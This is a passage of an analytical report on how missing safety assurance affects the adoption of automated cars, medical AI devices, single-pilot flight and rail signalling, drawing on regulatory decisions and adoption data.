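The regulator also has to find out about failures, and Cruise showed how much that depends on the company's honesty. The regulator may not hear about less serious failures at all, and for years the DMV learned from social media and the news when robotaxis got stuck and blocked a road. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes. Crash rates don't capture this kind of failure, in which one cause disables much of a fleet at once. The 2026 rules require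 companies to report such stops. They no longer require reports of how often safety drivers took over, which the DMV found gave little insight into safety.

Finally, deciding when to restore permission requires the same missing test. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. It has announced no timetable, and there seems to be no published figure for "reliably". If the DMV required the cars to enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, the 3/*r* rule would call for about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. Waymo can collect these in its current freeway testing, with specialists at the wheel. But it would also need a reason to believe that the next software update will not undo the result, which is harder to assume after the school bus recall.

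Granting permission in stages has produced assurance about ordinary injury crashes on city streets, although most of it came after the public was already riding in the taxis. It has not yet done so for fatal crashes, freeway driving, or rare situations in which a mistake usually does no harm.

### China's permits

Chinese cities also admit robotaxis in stages, from testing to trial service to paid service, usually within a marked zone. In August 2022, the search company Baidu received permission to charge for rides with no staff in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. National guidelines from December 2023 let such taxis operate with remote staff, each supervising at most three cars.

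China differs mainly in that many of the city governments that issue permits are also trying to build up the industry. The New Republic describes how Beijing and Shanghai combined pilot zones and licensing with investment in digital infrastructure, which helped Baidu and its competitor WeRide move quickly to commercial service. An analyst quoted there puts the combined fleet of Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai at about 3,000 vehicles, roughly the size of Waymo's at the time. Pony.ai left California after twice losing its permit there, but it already had a business in China, so the lost permits may not be why it left.

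China appears to have no public equivalent of Waymo's crash data, which include miles driven and a human benchmark. Chinese regulators may have such figures, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether China's faster expansion rested on better evidence of safety or on a greater willingness to proceed without it.

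## Why does the human driver stay responsible in most automated cars?

Nearly all automated cars on sale, unlike Waymo's taxis, need a driver who watches the road and is legally responsible for what the car does. A company that lets the driver look away has to show that its system is safe without help. It needs less evidence if it sells much the same software but requires the driver to supervise, because it can rely on the driver to catch mistakes. High costs and weak demand also discourage manufacturers from letting drivers look away. But people are not very good at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, so some of the risk remains.

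### Where assistance ends

SAE International, the engineering body that is also helping to write the aviation standard for machine learning, divides driving automation into levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, and do everything else | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road all the time | Tesla's supervised driving software |
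| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Take over when the system asks | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, within those conditions | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing | None yet |

Legal responsibility changes between Levels 2 and 3. The Star's *UN* (2024) explains that a person using a Level 3 system is not driving while it is on, but must take over when it prompts them to. According to S&P Global (2026), the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above. "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" are informal names for more capable Level 2 systems, in which the driver is still responsible.

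A system's level depends on what its maker promises, not on how much the software can do. Software that handles a whole trip across a city is Level 2 if the driver has to watch, while software that works only in traffic jams is Level 3 if the driver may read a book. A company that could not justify selling a learned system as automation can therefore still sell it as assistance, much as avionics makers give a neural network an advisory role in the cockpit.

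Moving up to Level 3 is demanding partly because a driver who has been reading needs time to take over, whereas a Level 2 system can hand back control at once. Drive Pilot gave its American users ten seconds, according to EVMagz. A car covers about 180 metres in that time at 40 mph, and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. The system has to handle everything that happens during those ten seconds, including whatever prompted the handover.

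Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 also takes more hardware. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto, a trade publication, that its newest Level 2 system would mainly need fully redundant steering, braking and power to become Level 3. At Level 2, the driver is the backup when something breaks. ISO 26262 also assigns many faults a lower integrity level when a driver can take control. Both the backup and the lower level depend on the driver paying attention.

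### Approval before sale, or checks afterwards

The European Union requires type approval, which means an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The United States uses self-certification, which RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains as a system where the maker declares that its vehicles comply with the rules and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. Because US federal standards don't cover how well software drives, a company can sell a Level 2 system without first showing a federal regulator any test results.

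European approvals rely heavily on regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), three of which deal with automated driving:

| UN regulation | Subject | Who is driving | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | Automated lane keeping (Level 3) | The system, until it asks the driver to take over | January 2021 |
| 171 | Driver control assistance (Level 2) | The human | September 2024 |
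| 185 | Automated driving systems in general | The system | Expected January 2027 |

Regulation 157 at first allowed automated driving at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. UNECE later raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. But each country's own law must also let drivers use these systems, and S&P Global names only Germany, the Czech Republic and Croatia as examples of countries where it does.

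Regulation 171 avoids that difficulty by stating that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" (EUR-Lex). It lets the car do much of the driving while sensors check that the driver is paying attention. In 2026 UNECE's working party on automated vehicles sent further extensions to the regulation to a vote. Norway's representative was concerned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system could bring assistance too close to automation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain and Japan asked for a pause to gain experience with the systems already allowed, according to *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, published by the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads.

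UNECE adopted its rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Governments voted on identical rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement and voted under the other one. François Guichard, the working party's secretary, expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News.

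The new rules require manufacturers to have their safety management audited throughout a vehicle's life, run credible tests, and present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also monitor the cars in use and fit them with data recorders. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), Guichard said the rules would "break that deadlock" after a decade of failed predictions. The rules should remove a legal obstacle in Europe, where Regulation 157 covered only lane keeping. But *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the rules rest on a safety case rather than a single performance figure. Each authority will still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

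### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Germany's vehicle authority approved Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021, initially for up to 60 km/h on motorways and later for up to 95. The system reached American customers in late 2023 on two expensive models, the S-Class and the electric EQS. Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, lists the American conditions:

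- certain stretches of highway in California and Nevada
- no faster than 40 mph
- daylight and good weather
- lane markings that the car could read

Drive Pilot cost customers $2,500 a year and required the right hardware. According to EVMagz, the car also needed another vehicle to follow. The system was mostly useful in daytime traffic jams.

In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz confirmed that its updated S-Class would not have Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. A spokesperson said the system didn't have "much benefits" for customers and that a better one would follow in two or three years. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. Mercedes-Benz also told WardsAuto that getting Level 3 certified state by state was complex. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series because it sees too little demand to make a profit. Stellantis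 shelved its system in 2025, and S&P Global reports that the company cited the complexity of validation as well as cost and limited interest.

The replacement at Mercedes-Benz does far more but leaves the driver responsible. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that drivers in Germany will be able to take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h from the end of 2026. A related system for city junctions and traffic lights will follow in the first half of 2027. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that hands-free driving will work at up to 85 mph on approved American highways. American drivers will have to watch the new system, whereas the earlier one drove itself at 40 mph.

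Mercedes-Benz's change from Level 3 to Level 2 is documented, and it happened even though regulators in both countries had approved Drive Pilot. Assurance probably mattered indirectly, because the narrow conditions that made the system easier to justify also made it less useful. Mercedes-Benz is still developing a Level 3 version for speeds up to 81 mph.

### Tesla's supervised software

Tesla began releasing its "Full Self-Driving" software, which handles city streets as well as highways, to selected American customers in 2020. By late 2022, anyone in North America who had paid for it could use it. S&P Global describes version 12 as "end-to-end", meaning that a learned system turns camera images into driving commands with few hand-written rules. Engineers cannot trace such a system's behaviour to written requirements, but Tesla did not need to, because it sold the software as Level 2 and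 certified its own cars.

European customers had to wait while RDW tested the software for more than 18 months. RDW approved it on 10 April 2026, for use in the Netherlands only. Some of its functions went beyond Regulation 171, so RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that does not fit the existing rules. Sensors check that the driver is watching the road and has hands free to take the wheel. A driver who keeps looking away gets warnings and then temporarily loses the use of the system.

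According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June, the authority spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, with over 1,000 test runs of its own. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe with the software to data from recent Teslas without it. At the US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, ordinary drivers would have fewer than one injury over that distance, so the mileage by itself could not show that the software reduces injuries.

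By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven another 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". At the US rate, ordinary drivers would have about 11 reported injuries over that distance, so a record with none would be encouraging. However, RDW does not explain which incidents count as relevant, and the record covers the software and its drivers together, without showing how often drivers had to step in. RDW has also become more cautious, calling the system safer than other driver assistance when it announced the approval but only "at least as safe" in June.

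Approval in the rest of the EU has depended partly on whether Tesla's software can exceed speed limits. The software originally let a driver set a speed up to 50% above the limit, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Vimal (2026) reports in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* that Sweden's transport administration wanted the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed this ability. In November, RDW approved a lower margin of 10%. Tesla also tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the software Tesla Assisted Driving. A regulator can check these restrictions easily, whatever the network does internally.

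EU countries are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving software across the EU. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that France, one of the main critics, now plans to vote in favour. A rejection would cancel the Dutch approval and those of nearly a dozen other countries that have accepted the software. ETSC is still asking governments to vote no. *L'Europe vote le 15 décembre sur le FSD de Tesla* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the software broke the speed limit on 16 of 29 stretches of road in 30 km/h zones in Brussels.

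European caution delayed Tesla, but the lack of an assurance method does not explain the whole delay. The exemption procedure was available, but Tesla still had to show RDW that it met the requirements. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that the company pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill.

### How well do people supervise?

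Better software may not make a supervised car safer, because the driver may pay less attention. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. If an update makes mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver, who now hardly ever has to step in, relaxes and catches only 90%, mistakes get through at the same rate. These figures are invented, but investigators have repeatedly found drivers who stopped paying attention.

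Even people whose job is to supervise an automated car can do it badly. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash.

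NHTSA found similar lapses among ordinary owners when it investigated Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for at least ten. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles for an update to strengthen the warnings meant to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 but opened another into whether the recall had worked, partly because crashes continued after the update.

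These investigations started from crashes, so they show that supervision can fail but not how often it does. In a study published in 2024, the IIHS, the insurers' research institute, observed 14 people who were new to Autopilot during normal use. They drove more than 12,000 miles with it on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. They soon learned to respond before the reminders became more insistent. The researchers concluded that reminders change what drivers do but don't necessarily make them more attentive. The group was small, and newer systems may do better because Tesla now monitors drivers' eyes with a camera as well as checking their hands on the wheel.

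Better driver monitoring has not resolved safety concerns about partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes, but the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 in which drivers were using it. The European Transport Safety Council quotes the board's head, Jennifer Homendy, as concluding in March 2026 that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety on insurance claims and crash records found little evidence that partial automation prevents more crashes than features such as automatic emergency braking already do. It did not show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall.

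In February 2023 Tesla also recalled about 363,000 cars because its more capable software could roll through stop signs or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. NHTSA now has two open investigations into the software, one into traffic violations such as running red lights and the other into whether it warns drivers when glare, dust or something else degrades the camera images. A failure to warn is a particular problem in a supervised system, because the driver may not know that the cameras are no longer working properly.

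Supervision therefore reduces the risk from software that nobody has fully assured, but the size of the reduction has not been measured well. It shifts responsibility to the driver much more than it reduces the risk. The driver is legally responsible for the software's mistakes that they fail to correct, including ones that came with little warning, while the company decides how the software behaves and when to update it.

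Europe is also less able than the US to learn from crashes because, as ETSC points out, it has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate them independently. RDW has asked Tesla for monthly reports instead of annual ones, which should help. At a July meeting, a Swiss representative asked who would analyse the data from other countries that accept the Dutch approval. According to ETSC, RDW answered that it would contact those countries' authorities if something happened.

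### Britain's attempt to move responsibility

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, is meant to tie legal responsibility to control of the car. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human watching. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that occur while the system is in control. That person must still take over when the system alerts them to do so, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If no one in the vehicle has that role, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

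The Act also deals with problems that arose elsewhere. A company commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds what they need, as Cruise did in California. Misleading marketing can be an offence too, which would make it risky to sell a Level 2 system in Britain under a name like "Full Self-Driving". Inspectors will be able to investigate what went wrong in an incident without having to assign blame.

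Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government announced plans to start pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027. Until a car is authorised, its driver remains responsible, however capable the software is.

The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, so it addresses one of Koopman's objections to Waymo's figures. But nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive or how often they crash. The authority will have to estimate their crash rate before it can judge whether a company has met the standard.

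## How much of the delay was due to missing assurance?

Missing assurance delayed adoption in several of these cases, but it was rarely the only cause, and in some it hardly mattered. Hospitals make little use of many AI devices that already have clearance. Railways are slow to install conventional signalling that has had binding specifications for more than 20 years. Ford closed its self-driving company because of cost and performance.

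The causal question is whether adoption would have come sooner if there had been an accepted way to show safety and nothing else had changed. As a simplification, suppose a product launches once the technology works well enough (date *C*), accepted evidence of safety exists (date *A*) and somebody will pay for it (date *B*). Then:

launch = max(*C*, *A*, *B*)

delay due to missing assurance = max(0, *A* − max(*C*, *B*))

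If the technology works in 2024, buyers appear in 2026 and the evidence regulators need is available in 2030, missing assurance has delayed adoption by four years. If buyers don't appear until 2029, it has delayed adoption by only one year, even though regulators would have refused the product since 2024. The dates can also affect each other, because investors may not fund a product with no clear route to approval.

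### Four tests

Nobody can observe these dates directly, but four questions give indirect evidence.

- *Did the capability already work outside the regulated use?* If it did, poor technology is a less likely explanation. But the outside use is often easier. Driverless metros, for example, don't have to recognise a person on the track.
- *Did adoption follow once an authority gave approval?* If an approved product goes unused, something else was probably holding it back too.
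- *Did the same product spread faster where rules were looser?* This comes closest to an experiment, though places differ in more than their rules.
- *Did firms change their plans and say why?* A dated explanation is valuable, but a company may find it more comfortable to blame a regulator than to admit that its product was too expensive.

The delay of Tesla's supervised driving software in Europe is the case that best meets these tests, because North American owners had the software years earlier and Europeans took it up quickly after the Dutch approval. But the Dutch authority's testing took up less than half of the time between the North American and European launches. Some of the delay came from slow rule-making at the UN, and some may have been reasonable caution about a product with known faults.

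### Cleared medical devices that few patients encounter

Medicine is the best place to look for adoption after approval, because the FDA has authorised so many AI devices. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Liao, 2026) examined American insurance claims from 2018 to 2023 for AI services with their own billing codes. Doctors used these services 14,133 times, for 8,272 of about 16 million patients, or roughly one in 1,900. Annual use grew from 335 to 6,939, but three-quarters of all uses were of a single service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. An earlier analysis, *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance*, found that only two kinds of device had more than 10,000 claims, those for coronary artery disease and diabetic eye disease.

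Billing claims undercount use because a hospital that pays for software from its own budget doesn't file a claim for it. They also suggest that financing, and not only missing assurance, may have delayed adoption. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* calls financing "the gatekeeper" of clinical adoption and counts just 16 billing codes for medical AI, at a time when the FDA had already cleared hundreds of devices. Without a code, a hospital has to recover the cost of the software another way, such as by saving staff time.

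Surveys of hospitals suggest much wider use. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 American hospitals in 2025:

| Use of AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded consultations | 73% |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
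| Answering patients through a chatbot | 32% |

A hospital counts as a user even if only one department has one tool, so the 55% doesn't mean that software checks half of all scans. Still, note-taking tools, which need no approval, overtook image readers, which the FDA has been clearing for many years. Some form of generative AI was used by 77% of hospitals. The 2024 figure was 32%, but it may cover only tools built into the hospital's record system. The 2025 figure for those tools was 61%.

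This fits the idea that approval slows adoption, but the products also differ in other ways. A note-taking tool can save a doctor time at every appointment and does not need well-structured patient data. The survey also found that, after adjusting for other characteristics, hospitals with record software from Epic, the market leader, were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than those with other software. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system were 24 points more likely to use it than independent ones, and those with high operating margins were 13 points more likely than the rest. The FDA's rules are the same for all of them, so approval can't explain these gaps.

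Hospitals may also hesitate because they can accept that a cleared device is safe and still have no evidence that buying it would help patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found randomised trials reported for only six of 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023, and Lunde found that evaluations of patient outcomes are also very rare.

### One pilot in the cockpit

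Airlines could get more flying out of each crew if one pilot handled the cruise while the other slept. EASA studied this idea, along with a later step in which a single pilot would fly the whole trip. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single-pilot operations research* (2025), the project had been running since 2021. Researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre used workshops, surveys and simulator experiments to look for ways one pilot might be less safe than two.

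In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise is as safe as having two. It was concerned about how the aircraft would detect that the lone pilot had collapsed or become drowsy, and how well a pilot who had just woken up would fly. It also listed the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as toilet breaks. EASA's rulemaking will now concentrate on new cockpit aids for two-pilot crews. If those aids prove beneficial on ordinary flights, the agency may reconsider smaller crews.

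Pilots' unions had opposed the plan from the start. The European Cockpit Association argued in a position paper that the plan would take "highly qualified safety professionals" off the flight deck and leave one pilot at the controls for long periods. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the unions were worried about job security as well as safety. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) says the pause followed strong union opposition, but EASA gives only safety reasons for it.

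These motives are hard to separate. Pilots stand to lose work, but they also know what can go wrong on a long night flight, and a union would raise the same points about fatigue whether it cared more about jobs or safety. Passengers might also distrust a flight with a single pilot, even with good evidence that it is safe. If EASA eventually accepts the safety case and airlines still fly with two pilots, labour relations or public trust will be a more likely explanation than missing assurance.

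The case is also weak evidence about learned systems in particular, because much of the missing evidence concerns sleep, illness and teamwork. Even a perfect method for certifying neural networks would not settle questions such as how quickly the second pilot can wake up.

### What new signalling costs

The European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), a common signalling system meant to replace more than 20 national ones, is a useful comparison because it uses conventional software. Its first technical specifications became binding in 2002. If the lack of methods for assuring learned systems were the main obstacle to new technology on railways, ERTMS should have spread fairly quickly.

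In a 2017 audit, the European Court of Auditors found the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) in operation on 8% of Europe's most important rail corridors. The *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026) from ERA, the EU's railway agency, reports that by the end of 2024 the train control part of the system covered about 10% of the wider trans-European network and 19% of the vehicle fleet.

The auditors put much of the blame on cost:

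- In Denmark and the Netherlands, equipping a kilometre of line cost €1.44 million on average, including associated work such as renewing the equipment that controls points and signals.
- Refitting an existing locomotive cost between €375,000 and €550,000, and sometimes almost €1 million.
- On a new locomotive, the equipment added about €300,000, around 15% of the price of the whole machine.

Each railway pays its own costs, but most of the benefits go to the rail sector as a whole. Germany's infrastructure manager had little reason to replace national systems that already worked well. Certification and authorisation took one to two years on average, a small part of a programme that has been running since the 1990s.

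Railway equipment also lasts about 30 years. If a railway replaces an equal share of its trains each year, a feature that comes only with new trains will reach a third of the fleet after ten years. A certified obstacle detector could therefore spread slowly too. It might also have to wait for automated driving, which the Austrian Court of Audit's *Swiftly putting a single European rail system on track* (2026) describes as still in early development within ERTMS.

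Comparisons between countries can also mislead, as with ERTMS. By 2017, 59% of investment in ERTMS lines was outside Europe. According to the auditors, this was because projects there generally involved a new line with no older signalling, built by one company in one country.

Other cities already had approved driverless metros when London considered driverless trains for the Underground. A leaked Transport for London document, described in CiTTi Magazine's *Autonomous London Underground network too costly, states leaked TfL report*, put the capital cost at more than £7 billion and the net cost, after savings and extra revenue, at £5.6 billion. According to the document, the idea would be better value if combined with a line upgrade and new trains. The train drivers' union, which had its own reasons to oppose the plan, told The Independent that there was no economic case for it. Cunningham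 (2024), in *TfL has officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London*, reports that Transport for London dropped its investigation because the costs would far outweigh the benefits.

### Argo AI

Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they both backed, in October 2022. It had more than 2,000 employees and had been considering a stock market listing 18 months earlier. *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) reports that Argo could not find other investors and that Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's finance chief expected to wait more than five years for a return on fully self-driving cars, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said they would need billions more in investment.

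Ford's move from Argo to driver assistance, which needs much less evidence of safety, looks like a case of redirection, but Ford gave other reasons for it. *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown* (Wessling, 2022) quotes Farley as saying that the industry had invested more than $100 billion without anyone finding a profitable business model at scale. Farley also wanted breakthroughs in cheap sensors, software that needs less computing power, and networks that "can learn to operate a car more safely than a human".

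The last item is about missing capability. Argo was already running cars in Austin and Miami with the ride company Lyft, and Waymo had been carrying public passengers in Phoenix for two years, so American rules didn't prohibit such a business. A long and uncertain path to proving safety may have added to the five-year wait, but Ford's public statements don't show that it did.

### Rules written for steering wheels

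General Motors did blame regulation when it dropped the Origin, a robotaxi that its Cruise subsidiary had designed without a steering wheel or pedals. American vehicle safety standards assume a human driver. In a 2022 rule, the US Department of Transportation acknowledged that terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel" mean little for vehicles without manual controls. Sidley notes that the standard for electronic stability control also assumes that somebody is steering. NHTSA researchers reviewed 81 standards to see how they could apply to unusual vehicle designs.

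General Motors first asked for an exemption in 2018, for a car based on the Chevrolet Bolt, but withdrew that petition in 2020, according to Carrier Management (2024). In 2022 it asked to deploy up to 2,500 Origins a year. Reuters' *GM slams brakes on self-driving vehicle without steering wheel* (2024) reports that in July 2024 the company delayed the Origin indefinitely and switched to a new version of the Bolt. NHTSA still hadn't acted on the petition by then.

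The company's chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders that the switch dealt with "regulatory uncertainty" caused by the Origin's unusual design. This is one of the clearest public explanations for a change of plan in any of the four sectors. But Benzinga's *GM's Cruise abandons pedal-less Origin autonomous vehicle* reports that Barra also said each Bolt would cost much less. The Daily Upside's *GM pulls the plug on driverless, brake pedal-less, steering wheel-less robotaxi* adds that General Motors had lost more than $8 billion on Cruise since 2017. Cruise had said in September 2023 that approval was "just days away", a month before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

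The legal obstacle also had little to do with assurance. A rule that requires a brake pedal blocks a car without one, however well its software drives. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, won the first exemption for paid rides without human controls in July 2026. NHTSA's administrator told Reuters that Zoox could deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years (Roy, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). The agency had found the vehicle as safe as one that met the outdated standards it waived, but the administrator said it still wanted to make sure that the driving system would "operate appropriately", so the exemption did not settle the assurance question.

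*Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides. NHTSA is also rewriting its standards. In March it proposed dropping the gear display requirement for vehicles without manual controls, and in June it proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals.

### How the cases compare

The outcome column in this table classifies each case on the assumption that missing assurance caused the outcome. The last column rates the evidence for that assumption.

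| Case | Outcome | Worked elsewhere? | Adopted once approved? | Faster under looser rules? | Firms changed plans and said why? | Rival causes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation:** neural networks kept out of levels A and B | Restriction | In research only | None approved | Unclear | Some applicants, unnamed | Unreliable networks, few finished products | Strong for the limit, weak for its effect |
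| One pilot during cruise | Delay | Unclear | Not approved | No example | No | Fatigue, jobs, public trust | Moderate, but mostly not about AI |
| Daedalean's move to weapons | Redirection | In flight tests | None approved | Planned | No reason given | Military demand | Weak |
| **Rail:** driverless trains on open lines | Delay | Only where few obstacles appear | None approved | Unclear | No | Short detection range, cost, slow renewal | Weak |
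| **Medicine:** generative AI devices | Delay | Yes, as unreviewed tools | Too few to tell | Yes, as unreviewed tools | Partly | Errors in open-ended text | Moderate |
| Device makers choosing administrative tools | Redirection | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes, but unnamed | Easy sales, time saved | Moderate |
| **Cars:** Tesla's software in Europe | Delay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Added restrictions | Known faults, slow rule-making | Strong |
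| Robotaxis limited to permitted areas | Restriction | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No | Performance, cost of each new city | Moderate |
| Mercedes-Benz's return to Level 2 | Redirection | No | No, withdrawn | No | Yes, little benefit to customers | Cost, weak demand | Weak |
| General Motors' Origin | Redirection | No | No decision | Unclear | Yes, regulation and cost | Outdated rules, losses, the Cruise crash | Weak |
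| Argo AI's closure | Redirection | In small services | Not the obstacle | No | Yes, cost and performance | Cost, performance | Very weak |

The tests work worst where assurance is most lacking. No level A network has been approved, so nobody can observe what airlines would do with one. A low rating can therefore reflect a lack of evidence as easily as a weak effect.

### Unsafe or only unproven?

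Attributing the delay to missing assurance assumes that the delayed systems might have been good enough to use. If nobody can show that a system is safe, it may be unsafe. In that case, the system's unreliability caused the delay, and no new assurance method would fix that.

Failure to show safety is evidence of danger only if a safe system would probably have succeeded. In the rail test of 300 encounters with an obstacle, a camera that misses 0.1% of obstacles has a 74% chance of finishing without a miss, while one that misses 2% has a 0.2% chance. If an assessor thinks a camera is equally likely to be either and then sees it fail, the probability that it is the worse one rises from 50% to 79%.

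An aircraft function that meets the target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would almost certainly have none in 300,000 hours of testing. But a function 100 times worse would also have none 97% of the time, so a test without failures barely helps an assessor tell the two apart. A developer's inability to prove that its landing system meets level A therefore doesn't show whether the system is excellent or dangerous.

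The two explanations can therefore be told apart in some cases. Direct measurement showed that the German project's obstacle detector wasn't ready, because it couldn't see as far as the required 600 metres. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a recall meant to prevent this. Better methods of assurance would not have made either system acceptable as it stood, though better testing might have exposed the faults sooner.

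The clearest example of missing paperwork does not involve AI. The Austrian Court of Audit found that five parts of the new signalling system were technically complete but idle because the ministry had not approved them, owing to legal uncertainty about which authorisations they needed. The auditors expected the new equipment to be safer than what it would replace, so in this case the delay itself probably increased risk.

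Waymo's city service is the best example of an unproven system that later turned out well. When the company opened it to the public in 2020, it had driven far too few miles to show how its injury rate compared with that of human drivers. Its safety record since then has been good. Waymo has changed the software many times, so this record doesn't prove that the 2020 version was equally safe, but it does show that a system unproven at launch isn't necessarily dangerous.

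EASA's decision on smaller crews is hard to attribute to missing assurance alone. Several items on its list are known hazards without an adequate remedy, although the phrase "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" suggests only a lack of proof. For example, if a lone pilot collapses and nothing in the cockpit detects it, the aircraft is less safe than one with two pilots awake. Developers need to build a reliable monitor as well as gather evidence that it works.

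For neural networks in aviation's most critical functions, how much of the delay was due to missing assurance depends on whether engineers have something to check the network against. They can compare a collision-avoidance network with the table it imitates, but they have no such table for a network that has to find a runway in fog from camera images, so nobody yet knows whether a network good enough to land an airliner by itself already exists.

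## Does missing assurance slow the spread of AI as a whole?

Missing assurance slows the adoption of AI in functions that need certification, such as landing an airliner. There is little sign that it slows adoption in the rest of the economy, and even less that it slows the development of more capable models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known argument for a broader effect. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, partly because people can put it to important uses only as fast as safety allows.

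### The argument that AI will spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, and divide its progress into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation, in their usage, turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and diffusion follows as organisations, laws and habits change. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around a model, even though models can improve in months.

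Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about safety is a list of about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", in which an organisation makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. For example, courts use such predictions to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and child protection agencies use them to look for likely maltreatment. Most of these systems apply simple, decades-old statistical techniques to a few hand-picked factors. None uses a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that use lags decades behind invention in these fields. They give safety as a major reason, because testers find it hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation.

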